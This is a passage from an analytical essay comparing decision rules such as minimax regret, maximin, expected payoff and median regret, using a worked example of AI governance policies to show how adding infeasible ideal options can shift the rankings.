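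A more political objection is that feasibility screens favour the status quo. Lawford-Smith quotes the philosopher Juha Räikkä on the tendency to reject new proposals as "impossible" or "utopian", and points out that people could once have asked whether ending slavery was feasible. Carey warns that governments that are too pessimistic about feasibility can settle for less valuable results, and that the path they take may put better ones out of reach. Unprecedented proposals are especially likely to be screened out, because people often judge feasibility by whether something similar has already worked.

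HM Treasury's procedure shows how screening options could favour current arrangements. These go through to the shortlist whether or not they meet the objectives and success factors, because officials need them for comparison. In HM Treasury's worked example of a road-building programme, the planners reject the widest network, the most elaborate design and the fastest schedule. But the shortlist should normally include a more ambitious version of the preferred option, and HM Treasury tells officials not to understate the costs and risks of carrying on as before.

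The best reply to the objection is that analysts can revise a screen, because feasibility changes with knowledge. In Hamlin's example, nobody could achieve space flight in the early twentieth century, although no law of nature ruled it out. HM Treasury's workshop procedure requires a short written reason for each rating, including the evidence and assumptions. Officials may have to return to the longlist if new evidence shows that a shortlisted option won't work.

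That last rule mainly removes options that have become doubtful. Analysts also need a rule for restoring bold policies that officials have already rejected, because nobody is likely to gather evidence about them. The written reason could therefore include a date for reconsidering the policy and the events that would bring that date forward. For a global AI pause, analysts might record that the national government could not secure one in December 2026 because its rivals had not accepted inspections, and schedule a review for a year later, or sooner if a rival agreed to admit inspectors.

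## Which ways of ranking stay stable when the menu changes?

Adding ideal options to the menu doesn't change how expected payoff, maximin or pairwise comparison ranks the three realistic AI policies. But each of these rules puts a different policy first. Someone who gives up minimax regret because a perfect pause can affect its ranking still has to choose among the three rules, and each has a drawback.

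The table shows the order of the realistic policies on each of the four menus in the worked example. It leaves out the ideals' ranks.

| Rule | Realistic menu | With perfect pause | With flawless treaty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation | Light regulation, licensing, slowdown | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation |
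| Expected payoff, equal weights | Light regulation, licensing, slowdown | Same | Same | Same |
| Maximin | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation | Same | Same | Same |
| Pairwise regret | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown | Same | Same | Same |
| Regret against the median | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown |
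| Regret divided by the benchmark | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation |
| Shortfall from light regulation | Light regulation, licensing, slowdown | Same | Same | Same |

### Expected payoff and the price of probabilities

With equal weights on the three scenarios, light regulation averages 60 points, licensing 58.3 and slowdown 45. Each average uses only the policy's own payoffs, so adding an ideal option to the menu can't change it.

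Ranking by average regret gives the same order on every menu, because the average benchmark is the same for every option and cancels out.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply probabilities, and in this example the top-ranked policy depends on them. If M and S are equally likely, light regulation ranks first when the probability of H is below about 38 per cent, licensing when it is between about 38 and 71 per cent, and slowdown when it is higher. Equal weights give H a probability of 33 per cent, close to the threshold where licensing overtakes light regulation.

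Rankings based on equal weights also depend on how the analyst divides the future into scenarios. To assess a campaign for a pause, the analyst split H into a version where rivals cooperate and one where they refuse. The three realistic policies score the same in both, so the split shouldn't change their ranking. But giving all four scenarios equal weight moves licensing into first place, with an average of 51.25 points, ahead of light regulation at 47.5 and slowdown at 43.75. An analyst who has judged H to be one-third likely can avoid this by dividing that third between the two versions of H.

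Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this weakness isn't a good reason to prefer another rule. He proves that no rule for choosing without probabilities can meet all of these conditions:

- Adding an option never changes how two others compare.
- Splitting a scenario into two identical copies changes nothing.
- If only two options are available and swapping the payoffs of two scenarios turns one into the other, they rank equally.
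- An option ranks above any option it dominates.
- The comparisons fit together, so if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.

The proof needs only three options.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before scenario 2 is split into 2a and 2b, x is worth 2 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, while y is worth 1 and 2, so they rank equally. The split can't change that, because x and y each have the same value in 2a as in 2b. Options y and z also rank equally, because swapping scenarios 1 and 2b turns one into the other. Putting all three on one menu can't change either comparison, so x and z must rank equally too, even though z dominates x.

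Minimax regret violates the condition about adding options. Anyone who requires that condition and refuses to use probabilities has to give up one of the other conditions.

### Maximin and the price of caution

Maximin violates the dominance condition. Slowdown is worth 40, 45 and 50 points in the three scenarios. A policy worth 40, 90 and 80 would be equally good in the first scenario and much better in the other two, but maximin would rank the two policies equally because both have a worst payoff of 40.

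Maximin's recommendation can also change when the same amount is added to every policy's payoff in one scenario. This violates a requirement that TU Delft's slides call *bonus invariance*. Suppose every policy were worth 50 points more in H than the analyst had assumed. The worst payoffs would become 70 for licensing, 60 for light regulation and 45 for slowdown, so slowdown would fall from first place to last. All the regrets would stay the same. Maximin's sensitivity to such changes is a serious drawback for AI policy, since nobody has a good estimate of how bad things would be in general if alignment is hard.

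One less extreme version, the *Hurwicz rule*, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. Slowdown ranks first if the weight on the best payoff is below about 29 per cent, licensing if it is between about 29 and 57 per cent, and light regulation if it is higher. Adding ideals doesn't change how these policies rank, but the planner has to defend a weight that reflects their optimism, which is probably no easier than defending a probability.

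Planners could instead agree on a range of probabilities and rank options by their lowest expected payoff within it. *Choice Structures in Games* notes that under this rule, adding or removing options never changes the order of the others. Suppose planners agree that H has a probability of between 20 and 50 per cent, and that M and S are equally likely. Licensing then ranks first, with a lowest expected payoff of 51.25. All three policies do worse as H becomes more likely, so the rule in effect uses only the 50 per cent figure. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, object to this kind of rule because it lets the most extreme probabilities determine the ranking. Still, it is a reasonable compromise for a group that can agree on a range but not on a single probability.

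### Comparing two policies at a time

*Pairwise regret* compares two policies as if they were the only options and favors the one with the smaller maximum shortfall against the other. Licensing beats light regulation because it falls at most 15 points short, while light regulation falls up to 20 points short of licensing. Licensing also beats slowdown, with maximum shortfalls of 10 and 30 points respectively, and light regulation beats slowdown, with 30 and 45. The perfect pause cannot affect any of these comparisons.

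A drawback of pairwise regret is that with some payoffs the comparisons can go in a circle, which leaves no ranking. An analyst who uses it should say in advance how they will handle this. One option is to report the policies in the circle as unranked and let the decision maker choose among them on other grounds.

### Changing what regret is measured against

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best. With an even number of options, the median is halfway between the middle two. On the realistic menu, licensing is the middle policy in every scenario, so its maximum shortfall is 0, compared with 20 for light regulation and 30 for slowdown.

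Adding the perfect pause moves the medians to 35 in H and 62.5 in both M and S. The maximum shortfalls become 5 for licensing, 17.5 for slowdown and 25 for light regulation, so slowdown and light regulation swap second and third place, but licensing stays first. Licensing also stays first among the realistic policies when the analyst adds the treaty, with or without the pause.

Exaggerating the payoff of an ideal option doesn't change the median. If the pause's payoff in H rose from 90 to 200, the median there would still be 35. The mean would rise, however, and the maximum shortfalls from the mean would then be 30 for slowdown, 40 for licensing and 60 for light regulation.

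But an advocate can still move the median by listing more options. If the menu includes both the perfect pause and the costlier version, which is also worth 90 in H, the medians are 40, 50 and 55. Slowdown then ranks first among the realistic policies, with a maximum shortfall of 5, ahead of licensing with 10. Under ordinary minimax regret, adding the second pause wouldn't change the realistic policies' regrets, because it doesn't raise any benchmark further.

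Poor options can move the median too. Adding a policy worth 25 points in every scenario puts slowdown ahead of light regulation, even though licensing beats the added policy in every one. When options are packages of projects whose costs add up, the median equals the mean, and Anderson and Zachary show that a project the planner rejects can still change which others the planner selects. Median regret is therefore useful against a single inflated option, but analysts still need to check the menu.

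Dividing regret by the benchmark works less well. On the realistic menu, the largest proportional shortfall is 25 per cent for licensing, 50 per cent for slowdown and 75 per cent for light regulation. Adding the perfect pause changes these to 67, 56 and 89 per cent, so slowdown replaces licensing in first place. Slowdown stays first when the treaty is added as well, whereas ordinary regret ranks licensing first again.

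Proportional regret also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 points to every payoff does not change ordinary regrets, but on the realistic menu it moves light regulation, with a shortfall of 21 per cent, ahead of slowdown, with 24 per cent. Percentages are meaningful only if zero on the scale is meaningful, which is doubtful for a score that combines safety with economic benefits.

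British network planners tried multiplying the regrets in each scenario by a weight. Suppose H has a weight of w and the other scenarios have a weight of 1. With the benchmark in M still at 90, slowdown overtakes licensing once the benchmark in H exceeds 30 + 45/w. This threshold is 75, as before, when w is 1, and 120 when w is one half. Halving the weight would therefore keep licensing ahead of slowdown if a pause worth 90 points were added to the menu, but not if the pause were worth 130. The planner has to justify the weights, and the ranking can still change with the menu.

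Some analysts measure shortfall from a fixed baseline, such as current policy. If light regulation is the status quo, licensing falls at most 15 points short of it and slowdown at most 45, and adding an ideal option doesn't change those figures. But the status quo has zero shortfall from itself, so it ranks first unless another policy does at least as well in every scenario. Even the perfect pause would rank below light regulation, because it is 40 points worse in M. Licensing or slowdown would rank first if it were the status quo instead. A baseline is useful for showing how much worse a change of policy could turn out, but the choice of baseline largely determines which policy ranks first.

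### Looking for weaknesses instead of a winner

Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses regret but does not rank the options. Its developers write that it "does not determine the best strategy" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad). Instead, it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for the decision maker to consider.

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert simulated many different energy users making their own decisions, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They used a search program to choose 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the plausible futures. They then narrowed the analysis to the five assumptions that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as these varied.

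The combined policy can do better than the tax alone if energy users have different preferences and either the new technologies bring increasing returns to scale or users can learn about the technologies by adopting them. The last step is to search the full range of assumptions for counterexamples. If there are any, the analyst can use them to design new policies and repeat the process.

For AI policy, this means asking when licensing would go badly and what could be added to it. The answer is useful even to people who disagree about which policy ranks first. But the answer can depend on the menu if analysts use regret to measure how badly licensing does. Licensing has its largest regret in M on the realistic menu but in H once the perfect pause is included, so an analyst looking for its main weakness would find a different one in each case.

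The same thing happens when analysts count the scenarios in which a policy has small regret. If "small" means no more than 50 points, all three policies on the realistic menu pass in every scenario. Adding the pause makes licensing and light regulation fail in H, so only slowdown still passes in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule for deciding what counts as small and presume that decision makers set their own threshold.

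Setting a threshold for payoffs rather than regrets avoids this, because each policy is judged by its own payoffs, whatever else is on the menu. The results still depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 30 points, licensing and slowdown pass in every scenario, but light regulation doesn't. At 40, only slowdown passes in every scenario. At 60, slowdown fails in every scenario, while the other two pass in M and S.

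Counting futures may also bring back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. A policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures looks better than one that succeeds in 600 only if those futures deserve roughly equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to answer when the analyst counts possible futures directly. They also note that the method is too new to have a track record in long-term policy, so the case for it depends mainly on whether its reasoning is convincing.

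### How often the rules disagree in practice

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, applied 10 such rules to water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river. To compare two rules, they checked whether both put the same plan ahead in every pair of plans.

Minimax regret and equal-weight averages ranked 89 to 100 per cent of pairs in the same order. Minimax regret and maximin did so for 89 to 98 per cent of pairs in the Italian and Dutch cases, but for only 46 per cent in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so they tied under maximin.

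These results are reassuring about the choice of rule, but they don't test the effect of changing the menu, because each case used a fixed list of plans from earlier optimisation studies. In the AI example, agreement between rules would be misleading. Minimax regret and maximin agree on only one of the three pairs on the realistic menu, but they agree on all three after the analyst adds the perfect pause, so checking the distorted ranking against maximin would not reveal the distortion.

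Other comparisons found larger differences. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) found that the choice of method led to substantially different plans for a region of North Carolina. It recommends searching for options instead of fixing a list in advance. This would make it harder for an advocate to influence a regret ranking by proposing one convenient option, but the search needs realistic limits, or it will produce infeasible options such as a perfect pause. *How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) compared five measures on European energy policy and advises analysts to use several, including separate figures for a policy's average performance and how widely that performance varies.

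### A reporting routine for minimax regret

A planning office may have good reasons to keep minimax regret, for example when a group can't agree even on a range of probabilities. It can still show how the menu affects the ranking by publishing three things with it.

The first is the name of the option that sets each benchmark, along with any option of doubtful feasibility that would raise it. This list is short for the AI example.

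| Scenario | Benchmark from feasible options | Set by | With doubtful options |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 40 | Domestic slowdown | 90, set by the perfect pause |
| M | 90 | Light regulation | 110, set by the flawless treaty |
| S | 80 | Light regulation | No change |

The office should also publish the ranking with and without each doubtful option, recalculating the benchmarks each time. It has to test the options separately as well as together, because the pause and the treaty largely offset each other. Ten doubtful options would give 1,024 menus, but the analyst can skip any option that doesn't raise a benchmark and treat menus with the same benchmarks as one case.

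Finally, it should publish the switching values, so that readers can try their own estimates. Where two benchmarks are in doubt, a single number for each isn't enough, because the switching value for one depends on the other. Let b be the benchmark in H and c the benchmark in M, and keep S at 80. Licensing's regret in H is b − 30 and slowdown's regret in M is c − 45. Comparing these, and doing the same for light regulation, gives a simple rule for which realistic policy ranks first:

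- slowdown, if b is more than c − 15
- light regulation, if b is less than c − 65
- licensing, if b is between those values

With c at 90, slowdown needs a benchmark above 75 in H, and the perfect pause provides 90. Adding the treaty raises c to 110 and the threshold to 95, so the pause's 90 is no longer enough. For a reader who thinks a real agreement to pause would be worth 85 points in H, the ranking without the treaty depends on whether that agreement is feasible. That reader has reason to check who judged its feasibility and on what evidence.
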